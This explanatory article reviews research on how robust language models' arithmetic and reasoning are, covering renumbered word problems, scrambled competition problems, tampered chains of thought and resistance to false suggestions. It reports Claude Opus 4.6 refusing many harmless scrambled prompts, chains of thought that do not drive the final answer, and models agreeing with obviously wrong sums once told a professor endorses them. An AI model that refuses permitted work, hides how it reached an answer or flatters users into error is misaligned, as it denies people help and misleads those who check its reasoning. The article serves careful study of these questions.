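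*V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so *b* measures the effect of the change. The term *u*ₜ, called a random intercept, adjusts for how easy each template *t* is for the model. A model that can solve one version of Natalia's problem can probably solve most of the others, so without this term the analysis would wrongly count 50 versions as 50 independent pieces of evidence. To see how much *b* might vary by chance, the researchers refitted the formula 2,000 times, each time on a random resample of the templates.

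The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models. But 20 tests at the 5% level will produce about one false positive on average even if there are no real drops. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60% to 40%, was still significant.

The other drops may still be real. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average loss across all 20 was about 5 points. The chat-tuned Llama 3 8B lost 7 points and only just missed significance. However, all the models took the same 100 original problems, so one peculiarity of those problems could have lowered all their scores.

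Długosz and colleagues found such a peculiarity. The new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. In one template, the original total is 62 toys, but the new versions use totals between 100 and 500. To measure the size of the numbers, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in each problem. Natalia's problem scores 1.7 with 48 clips and 2.7 with 480. When they added this measure to the regression, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

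They also tried four other ways of writing the worked examples in the prompt. Two were in plain English, and two were in Python so that a computer did the final calculation. For five of the eight models, the significant drop disappeared with all four. Phi-2's drop persisted with both English prompts but not with the Python ones, which suggests that it set up the problems correctly and then made mistakes in the arithmetic. For Gemma 2B, the drop persisted with one English prompt but disappeared with the other, which had the model list the given quantities before solving the problem.

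The drop from the original problems to the new versions can disappear because a model does worse on the originals. With one of the English prompts, Llama 3 8B's score on the originals fell from 55% to 21%, which left much less room for a further drop. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, improved on both sets with the other English prompt. It got 72% of the originals and 71% of the new versions, compared with 69% and 61% before, so its earlier drop seems to have depended on the format of the prompt.

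Długosz and colleagues' reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic leaves out the longer problems and those with irrelevant clauses. They tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent or made by OpenAI. Their results weaken the claim that changing the numbers in a problem exposes a general inability to reason, but they do not show how robust today's best models are.

### The clause that should not matter

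The analysis in ICLR Blogposts found that adding clauses meant to be irrelevant caused statistically significant drops in performance for all 25 models. The dispute is about whether those clauses really were irrelevant.

In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both mistakenly subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, though a reader might also assume that the problem mentions them because they affect the answer.

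*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation. Apple did not release its irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each of 945 problems. They then had GPT-5.5 remove every clause that a reasonable person might take into account, which left 117. One says that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. The experimenters tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026. With all the clauses included, the results were close to those from 2024. With only the remaining 117, scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

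The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the test used the August 2024 version, which still showed a large drop even though the model had improved.

However, a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous, and a clause that confuses one language model is more likely to confuse another, so the filter may have removed some irrelevant clauses that are good at misleading models. The two models tried as filters often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, although the drops were not significant with either. Also, 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

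Ambiguity does not explain all the original mistakes either. In another of Apple's examples, Liam buys school supplies at given prices, and the task is to find how much he should pay now, assuming prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90. Because the question includes the word "now", a careful reader would use the current prices. The 65-point drop therefore probably includes both reasonable guesses about odd questions and failures to ignore an irrelevant detail, and nobody can separate the two without Apple's data.

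### Automatic renumbering

Writing templates by hand is slow, so Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated it in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. Their worked example is Natalia's problem. A language model first turns the problem into a formula, *clips* + *clips* / *divisor*, and a program checks that the original numbers give 72. The model then proposes new numbers, such as 30 clips and a divisor of 5, and the program calculates the new answer, 36. Finally, the model lists the wording changes needed, such as "half as many" to "a fifth as many", and the program makes them.

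The researchers changed the numbers in problems that the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B had already solved. The problems came from GSM8K and two sets of simpler word problems, MAWPS and MultiArith. On the renumbered GSM8K problems, GPT-OSS solved 88%, DeepSeek-R1 solved 81% and Gemma 4 solved 74%. On the simpler sets, all three solved between 97% and 100%.

Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%. Only the 12-point drop, for GPT-OSS, is a true before-and-after comparison, because only GPT-OSS had solved all the original problems. Gemma 4 had solved 81% of the full original set, so some of its 26-point drop may come from problems it could not solve in their original form. Even the 12-point figure may be too high, because GPT-OSS had solved each original once, and a model does not always solve the same problem again.

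Some of the new problems may also be faulty. The method produced an acceptable new version for 94% of the MAWPS problems and 96% of the MultiArith ones, but only 39% of the GSM8K ones. A program did the final check, and the researchers acknowledge that it could have missed subtle errors. The models did worst on GSM8K, where valid problems were hardest to make, as we would expect if some answers marked wrong were actually right. Vendrow and colleagues found that faulty questions had the same effect in the original GSM8K. The 12 points should therefore be treated as an upper estimate until someone checks by hand the problems the models failed.

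### Altering competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics contests. It alters their text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the order of the words, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains how to undo every change except the double negations.

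The best models lost little accuracy. Averaged over the 13 changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The open-weight models lost far more, up to 54% on average, and some scored zero under particular changes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

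Scores here can drop because a model has trouble unscrambling the text as well as because it has trouble with the mathematics. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well. The open-weight models failed mostly on changes that break words into letters or rearrange them in space. These are harder for models because they read text as tokens, which also makes it hard to count the *r*'s in "strawberry". On the 2024 problems, Gemini got 99% when the text snaked across the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns, though the mathematics was the same. Low scores are therefore weak evidence of poor mathematical reasoning. GPT-5.4's high scores are still good evidence that it does not depend on seeing a problem in its usual form.

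In a second experiment, the researchers asked models to solve several unrelated, unscrambled AIME problems in one reply and scored only the last answer. All the open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. The proprietary models were less affected. In three of the open-weight models, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last one. The researchers think this causes the errors, but they did not test it by blocking that attention. Some errors may also have come from replies that reached the length limit, because the researchers counted these as wrong.

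Comparing these results with those on GSM8K does not show whether robustness carries over to harder problems, because the studies used different models and different changes. Golikov and colleagues did not scramble any grade-school problems, so we do not know how much of the 54% the same models would have lost on Natalia's problem. They also tested only mathematics.

### How small errors add up

Harder problems often need more steps, and this alone lowers accuracy. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong, it solves an *n*-step problem with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it solves 90% of 10-step problems and 37% of 100-step problems.

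A model is more likely to solve a long problem if it corrects some of its mistakes. If it makes an error with probability *e* at each step and corrects a fraction *c* of its errors, its chance of completing *n* steps with no uncorrected errors becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. For a model that gets 99% of steps right, correcting half the errors raises the effective accuracy per step to 99.5%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 61%.

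| Steps | 99% per step | 99% per step, half the errors caught | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

One way simple arithmetic could predict performance on harder problems is through very small differences in accuracy, which grow with the number of steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right are less than 2 points apart on two-step problems like Natalia's, but more than 50 points apart on problems with 100 steps.

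The effect can also look like a failure of reasoning. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts measured how often Phi-3.5-mini gets additions right to estimate its accuracy on the three operations in the toy problem. The estimate was 87% with numbers close to the original and 82% with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic overall, although the estimate covers only one template.

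The formula makes the strong assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If a model makes all its mistakes on one kind of step, it can solve very long problems that don't include that step, so it will solve more long problems than the formula predicts. If a model's own earlier text distracts it, as Golikov and colleagues suspect, later steps will be less reliable than earlier ones and it will solve fewer long problems than predicted.

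The longer problems in GSM-Symbolic do not fit the simple formula well. If every clause added the same risk, each extra clause should multiply accuracy by the same factor. For Phi-3-mini, the first extra clause multiplied accuracy by 0.79 and the second by 0.59. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this kind of accelerating drop as a sign of pattern matching. It could also have occurred because the second clause added more work than the first. In the phone problem, the second clause requires the model to compare the bill with $10 and then take off a percentage. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves note that an extra clause does not always add exactly one step.

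### Making problems bigger under the same rules

A cleaner test would enlarge a problem without adding any new kind of step. Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, generate word problems from proof trees, which show how each fact in the solution follows from earlier ones. For example:

- Isabella has 17 apples, and Lucy has 10 more than Isabella.
- John has 11 apples, and Emily has 19.
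- Lucy has more apples than Sam, and the difference is the same as between Emily and John.
- How many apples does Sam have?

Lucy has 27 and the difference between Emily and John is 8, so Sam has 19. The tree has a width of 5, because the problem states five facts, and a depth of 2, because the answer is two steps from those facts. The researchers call the problem nonlinear because the last step combines two results the solver had to work out. In a linear problem, each step uses at most one such result, so the solver never has to keep one in memory while working out another.

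Accuracy fell as the trees got deeper and wider, and it fell most on nonlinear problems. GPT-4o failed on the most complex of these. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 did better, but the researchers were able to build a test set on which they solved only 5% and 11% of the problems, respectively. These models date from 2024 and January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. In most cases the decline was moderate, which fits an error-prone method better than a complete inability to handle problems larger than the familiar ones.

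Sentence order also mattered. Moving one sentence to the front of a problem changed accuracy, and the problem was easier if that sentence came from the beginning or end than if it came from the middle. The solution has the same steps in each case, so the number of steps cannot be the only thing that makes these problems hard for a model.

In a more famous study of enlarged problems, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, even though the problems were getting harder.

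A constant error rate per move could produce a result of this shape. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right, whatever the size of the tower, would solve 97% of towers with 5 disks (31 moves), 77% with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). On a graph of success against number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move. However, a constant error rate does not explain why the models wrote less.

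Critics also found problems with the test. Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), points out that the models had to write out every move, and that the solutions for large towers are longer than the models' answers were allowed to be. A tower of 15 disks, for example, takes 32,767 moves. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. The reply points out that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the study counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

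Those objections do not explain the whole effect. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiments with solvable puzzles and found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about 8 disks, whose solutions are short enough to write out.

The number of steps in a solution also doesn't measure how far ahead a solver has to look. For example, two mazes might each have a ten-step route. In the first, every wrong turn hits a wall at once. The second needs much more search, because the wrong turn at its first fork leads to a dead end only after nine steps. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar and colleagues, 2025) varies this lookahead in two kinds of task, finding paths in networks and planning proofs in ordinary language. Reasoning models did well on the simpler problems,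 then got abruptly worse as complexity increased. Most of the real networks and proofs in the study were within the range where the models succeeded, but a minority were well beyond it.

### Longer or less familiar?

A long problem can be more familiar than a short one. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in countless textbooks, and the same short rule works for any number of disks. River-crossing puzzles with several pairs are rarer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five moves of a solvable river crossing. Compounding errors cannot explain this, because the river crossing had the shorter solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few such river crossings in training.

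Natalia's problem can be made longer or less familiar. It becomes longer if she sells clips for two years and each month's sales depend on the previous month's, though every step is still ordinary arithmetic. It becomes less familiar if it keeps its two steps but all the numbers are written in base 9. Half of 48 is still 24, but 48 plus 24 is now 73, and a model trained mostly on base 10 might well answer 72.

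For the longer version, we can estimate the error rate per step from short problems, calculate how accurate the model should be over many steps, and check whether it does better or worse. We can't do the same for the base 9 version, because the error rate per step may be different. A model could make one mistake in a thousand ordinary additions and one in five in base 9, and we wouldn't find this out by testing it on more ordinary additions.

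Research problems are usually longer and less familiar than school problems. If a model fails on one, the failure alone does not show whether it made a slip in a long chain of steps it can normally do or met a step it could not do at all. More checking would help it catch a slip but might not help it with a step it cannot do.

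## What happens when the written reasoning is tampered with

A researcher can also leave the problem unchanged and plant a mistake in the model's written reasoning, such as "48/2 = 26" in Natalia's problem. These tests measure how much a model relies on its written steps. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, it should rely more on written steps when a problem requires more dependent steps.

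### Answers with and without the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test they cut the chain after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer straight away. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the tested model wrote the rest of the chain and answered.

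How much the answers relied on the written reasoning varied a lot between tasks. Leaving out the whole chain of reasoning changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra word problems in AQuA, but to less than 10% of grade-school science questions. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when mistakes were inserted into the chain. Replacing the chain with a row of dots did not improve accuracy over having no chain, so the benefit of writing steps did not come just from having more tokens to compute with.

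The researchers then used addition to control difficulty. They asked models of several sizes to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, and counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The two answers matched more often on easier sums and in larger models. On this measure, models rely least on their written steps for easy sums, which researchers often use to test them.

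But the measure is flawed, because a model that gets a question right both with and without written steps gives the same answer twice, whether or not it uses the steps. If its accuracy is *a* without steps and *b* with them, the two answers must match on at least a fraction *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% both ways on the easiest science questions, so at least 92% of its answers had to match. On AQuA it scored 28% without steps and 43% with them, so none of its answers had to match.

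Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. Some small models gave matching answers because they favoured one letter, such as (A). To correct for this, the researchers divided the rate of matching answers by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected measure followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before), and the researchers doubt that it is a good measure of whether written reasoning is faithful.

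They also repeated the addition test with Llama 2. They expected the model that relied most on its written reasoning to be larger for three-digit sums than for two-digit ones, but it was the 13-billion-parameter model for both. With only three sizes to compare, they could easily have missed a shift.

### Continuing from a wrong step

Comparing answers with and without steps shows whether a model needs its chain of thought, but not what it does with a mistake in one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this as follows:

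1. The model solves a problem in writing. They keep the problem only if the answer is right and the solution has at least three steps.
2. They corrupt one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
3. They delete everything after that step.
4. The model continues from there in the same reply, and they compare its final answer with the original one.

Asking for the answer in a new turn would have made it easier for the model to start again from the question. On GSM8K they changed a number or swapped an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard they inserted a false statement, such as one that confidently named a wrong option or ruled out the right one. The table shows how often the model gave a wrong answer, which they count as error propagation, with its accuracy before tampering in brackets.

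| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma, error propagation was about ten times as common on BIG-Bench Hard as on GSM8K. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where every question has four options and Jia and Mu inserted the same five kinds of false statement. The propagation rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma had 93% accuracy, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it had 36%. Jia and Mu regard this as their cleanest evidence, although the subjects may differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in training data.

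When Gemma got the right answer on GSM8K, it hardly ever mentioned the error. A language model acting as judge classed 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations as silent bypasses and 1.6% as corrections. This classification is much less reliable on the other test sets. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, the share of right answers classed as silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% across all three sets. The rewording could not affect the error propagation rate, because that depends on the final answer.

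Across all three sets, Gemma also gave a wrong answer more often when an early step was corrupted (33.5% of the time) than when a late one was (22.5%). This is partly because a late error leaves fewer steps for it to affect.

### Surviving a step that was never used

Two models could continue Natalia's problem from "48/2 = 26" and both answer 72. One checks each line against the question, calculates that half of 48 is 24, and uses that. The other had already calculated 72 from the question and does not use the line. Both would count as silent bypasses and look perfectly robust.

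In the longer version, where Natalia sells clips for two years, the model that compares each line with the question can still catch a wrong figure in month 7. The other model passed the easy test by ignoring its written steps, but it cannot work out the longer total in one pass, so it has to use the figures it has written, including the wrong one. A high score on easy arithmetic could therefore come from a habit of checking, which might help on hard problems, or from not needing the steps, which will not help.

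Under the Rasch formula, any disturbance lowers accuracy more on problems that a model can only just solve, which may also explain the higher rates on hard problems. If so, the wrong answer might have little to do with the content of the inserted error. Jia and Mu measured what share of the tokens that appeared only in the corrupted step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K the share was 38% after error propagation and 27% after a silent bypass, so the model seems to have used the wrong numbers. On BIG-Bench Hard the shares were 1.7% and 0.8%, a difference in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence.

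### Does difficulty explain almost everything?

The comparison between test sets has a confounder: GSM8K was both the easiest set for Gemma and the only one with numerical changes. Jia and Mu therefore tried false statements on GSM8K and numerical changes on harder tasks, including the long calculations in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. These are Gemma's rates of error propagation:

| Type of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
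|---|---|---|
| Number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With numerical changes, the rate rose 16-fold from the easy problems to the hard ones. Part of that rise comes from averaging, because most of the changes on GSM8K were swapped operators, which led Gemma to a wrong answer only 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for changed numbers. The 64.5% rate on the hard problems is still more than seven times the 8.6% rate. The size of the error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time on the hard arithmetic and 6.1% on GSM8K, while doubling it did so 66.4% and 5.9% of the time.

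The paper's most striking claim is that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of "explained deviance", compared with 0.8% for the type of change. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model's predicted probabilities fit what happened, and these percentages are shares of the total reduction in deviance. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 28,584 continuations. Adding the type of change reduced the deviance by 29, adding difficulty in four levels reduced it by another 3,567, and letting the two interact reduced it by a further 14.

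That is a share of the variation the regression explains, not of all the variation in the results. Judging from the published counts, the deviance before adding any of these factors was about 32,000, and the regression explains only about 11% of it. A low figure is common when each outcome is either right or wrong, but saying that difficulty explains about a tenth of the variation would have given readers a very different impression.

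The data also limit how much effect the regression can find for the type of change. All the changes at the hardest of the four levels are numerical, so the regression cannot compare the two types there, and most of the jump to 64.5% counts as an effect of difficulty. Yet false statements produced errors only 18.6% of the time on the same kind of calculation. This 46-point gap is larger than the overall gap between GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

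Perhaps errors spread when the problem is hard for the model and the corrupted step contains information the model needs. A changed number matters in a long calculation. In two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, numerical changes did less harm than false statements: 18.9% compared with 22.6% for evaluating true-or-false expressions, and 16.2% compared with 24.2% for counting objects. Jia and Mu suggest that the altered numbers were irrelevant in those tasks.

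Human labels weaken the comparison further. Two people classified 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the automatic labels, and they agreed with each other every time about whether the final answer was wrong. They also checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard cases that the program had marked as error propagation and found that the model's answer was right in 14. The program had usually mistaken a stray letter "A" for the model's choice. In a small random sample, they put error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order is the same but the differences are smaller. This fault should not affect the hard arithmetic because its answers are numbers, but the human sample did not include the numerical changes there.

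### Other small models

Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three test sets and followed wrong steps more often on each. When numbers in the written reasoning were changed, its error propagation rose from about 12% on GSM8K to about 78% on multistep arithmetic. This supports the idea that whether a model follows wrong steps depends on how hard the problem is for that model.

The test using false statements on GSM8K did not work for Llama. When the inserted text asserted a final answer, the model stopped writing in 97.7% of cases. The researchers left these results out of the comparison because stopping does not show that the model used the wrong step in a calculation.

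DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its rates of error propagation were much lower and varied less. Jia and Mu describe its results as an exception to the pattern because error propagation was rarer on MMLU than on GSM8K. However, the model was also more accurate on MMLU, so error propagation was still rarer where accuracy was higher. Its rates were nevertheless lower than its accuracy would suggest. On BIG-Bench Hard, it propagated errors 16.8% of the time at 20% accuracy, while Llama did so 65.5% of the time at 40% accuracy.

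The researchers think the model's training taught it to check its work. But they corrupted only the numbered solution that the model writes after its main reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from it. The model's GSM8K accuracy of 38.5% is also far below the usual 85% or so, partly because the researchers always took the most likely next token instead of sampling.

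All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none was new in 2026. The results are good evidence that a small model can rely more on its written steps as problems get harder, but they don't show whether this also happens in a current frontier model or, if it does, at what difficulty it starts.

### The same sums with larger models

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes in *Fragile Thoughts*, but only on GSM8K. They took the first part of a correct solution from the test set, changed one equation to give a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and asked 13 models to finish the solution. Each model did 100 problems, both with and without the error.

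| Model | Correct start | Start with a wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The larger models lost at most 8 points. Some pointed out the error. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called a wrong figure a typo and recalculated it. GPT-4o-mini, given the false sum 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54 and answered 27 without noting the error.

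Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, but Jia and Mu found error propagation of only 12.4% for the same model on the same test set. Jia and Mu corrupted the model's own solutions, whereas Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal asked it to continue part of someone else's, which may have made it more likely to rely on the text it was given. The type of corruption also differed, and a swapped operator may do less harm than a wrong result. Two reasonable ways of corrupting easy sums gave such different figures for one model that we should be cautious about using either to predict its behaviour on hard problems.

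### Reasoning models that recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used harder material. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each model's own chain of thought at five points and inserted, among other things, a wrong step, an invented theorem, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters. The model then continued eight times from each interruption. It counted as robust if at least five of the eight answers were right.

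Most of the models were robust almost every time in all three subjects. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B got 99.8% of answers right after one inserted wrong step and 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between insertions. The smallest model got 63.4% and 45.6% right.

The test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so these encouraging results may not extend to hard problems. The competition maths problems in the test were probably easy for QwQ-32B, even though most people would find them hard. Jia and Mu would also predict little error propagation on easy problems. Testing whether robustness falls as problems get harder would require problems that each model solves only some of the time.

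Some of the inserted errors may also have been correct steps. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step was that the new number equals 500 plus the original and meets this condition. Both claims are true, since the original number is 64 and 500 + 64 = 9 × 64 − 12. A language model wrote the altered steps, and if it often failed to make them wrong, the recovery rates are too high.

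Unlike Gemma on GSM8K, these models often reacted in words. About 15% of sentences in an undisturbed chain expressed doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", and the share rose sharply after most interruptions. Paraphrasing the chain instead removed most of the doubtful phrases, and the model continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes. Some of the additional mistakes may have occurred because paraphrasing damaged the content, since a check found that 7% of the paraphrased maths chains were not equivalent to the originals.

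The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover. A more direct test is to add the word "Wait" after an interruption. On the logic problems, adding it raised robustness by about 21 points when the interruption was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted early in the reasoning. After a wrong step, it raised robustness by less than 1 point, though most models had little room to improve. So the word clearly helps a model return to the question, but there is little sign that it helps the model find an error in the reasoning.

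Recovery also takes extra reasoning, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. A wrong step made most models' reasoning chains 9% to 32% longer, and a paragraph from Wikipedia made them at least 50% longer.

### Finding an error in arithmetic and elsewhere

von Recum and colleagues also compared how well models could find the first wrong step in a written chain of thought. Here the model has to examine the steps, so it cannot pass by ignoring them. These are some of the scores:

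| Model | Multistep arithmetic | Logical deduction | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.2% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89.4% | 31.4% | 30.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 90.3% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 76.4% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| o3 | 91.0% | 82.7% | 64.3% |

Four of the models are within 3 points of each other on arithmetic but range from 17.5% to 82.7% on logical deduction. Qwen3 is the worst of the five at finding arithmetic errors and the second best at finding errors in deduction. This is some of the most direct evidence against assuming that a habit of checking arithmetic carries over to other subjects. A ceiling on the arithmetic scores may partly explain the difference. The tasks all have definite answers, so the difference cannot come from answers being hard to check.

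### Judging the text itself

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful, rather than tampering with the reasoning. The questions covered logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, contradictions or reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance.

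Shen and colleagues report more unfaithful reasoning on very easy and very hard problems than on those in between, though the evidence for this U-shape is thin. The paper gives figures of 18% for easy logic questions and 38% for hard ones but none for the middle, and the graph's caption mentions only an increase with difficulty. On easy problems, models tended to justify an answer they already had, and on hard ones they skipped steps or contradicted themselves. If the U-shape is real, a test on very easy sums could overstate how often reasoning is unfaithful on moderately hard problems.

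Even when the answer was correct, the paper's experts judged 23% of the reasoning chains unfaithful, compared with 52% when it was wrong. However, the experts could see only the text, so they could not tell if a model had written a sound solution but got its answer some other way.

The study also compared the experts' labels with tampering tests, including Lanham's test of adding mistakes. It scored the tests by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a test flags most of the unfaithful chains without flagging many faithful ones. Averaged over the four models, adding mistakes beat random guessing by about 27 points on algebra but by only 4 to 11 points on the other three sets. In algebra each step usually depends on the one before, so changing one is informative, whereas an argument about biology may contain several loosely connected reasons, and the answer can stay the same when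 one is removed. A tampering test that works well on arithmetic may therefore measure reliance less well in other fields, whether or not the models behave differently there.

### Which models need to write the steps

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) measured how much the written steps add to accuracy. They took a model's accuracy when it could write steps first and subtracted its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. A result of 0 means the steps made no difference to accuracy, and 1 means the model always succeeded with them and never without them.

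For a model that ignores its written steps, this measure gives very different results from some of the other measures. Suppose a model works out the 72 internally, then writes a correct solution that has no influence on its answer.

| Measure | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers with and without steps (Lanham and colleagues) | The answers match, so reliance looks low |
| Continuing from a wrong step (Jia and Mu) | Silent bypass |
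| Recovering from an interruption (von Recum and colleagues) | Robust |
| Experts reading the text (Shen and colleagues) | Probably faithful, since the steps look sound |
| Accuracy gained from the steps (Dhoot and colleagues) | 0 |

The same behaviour can thus count as robust reasoning in one study and unfaithful reasoning in another, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

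Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models on five kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers. GPT-5.5 partly needed them, gaining 0.44 to 0.56 in accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 0.12. Most models could solve the deductive puzzles without written steps, but gpt-oss-120b could not, and OLMo 3 32B needed them at the two harder levels. The gain from written steps did not always increase with the intended difficulty.

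So researchers can't tell whether a model depends on its written steps in multiplication just by labeling the task "simple" or "hard". If Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both gave the right product after a wrong step, the result would be more impressive for GPT-5.5, which often fails without its steps, than for Claude Opus 4.8, which might have worked out the product without them.

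## Whether models resist false suggestions as problems get harder

The user can also introduce a mistake, for example by saying "I think it's 96" about Natalia's clips. To resist, a model has to work out that 96 is wrong and then contradict the user. Almost any model can spot the error in an easy sum, so a test with easy sums mostly measures whether the model will contradict the user. On a hard problem, a model could fail at either step.

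### False sums

In an early test, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) asked four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM whether they agreed with 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Each sum added two numbers from 1 to 50 and gave an answer at least 100,000 times the true total. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum. When the prompt added that the user was a professor of mathematics who agreed with the claim, all four models tended to agree too.

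The researchers conclude that the models agreed with sums they knew were wrong. The evidence that they knew is incomplete, because the models could not reliably agree with correct sums, and the researchers left those out of the test. A model could therefore get full marks by rejecting any odd-looking claim, without doing the addition. The professor's opinion still clearly changed the answers, although ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed little of this effect in preliminary trials in 2023.

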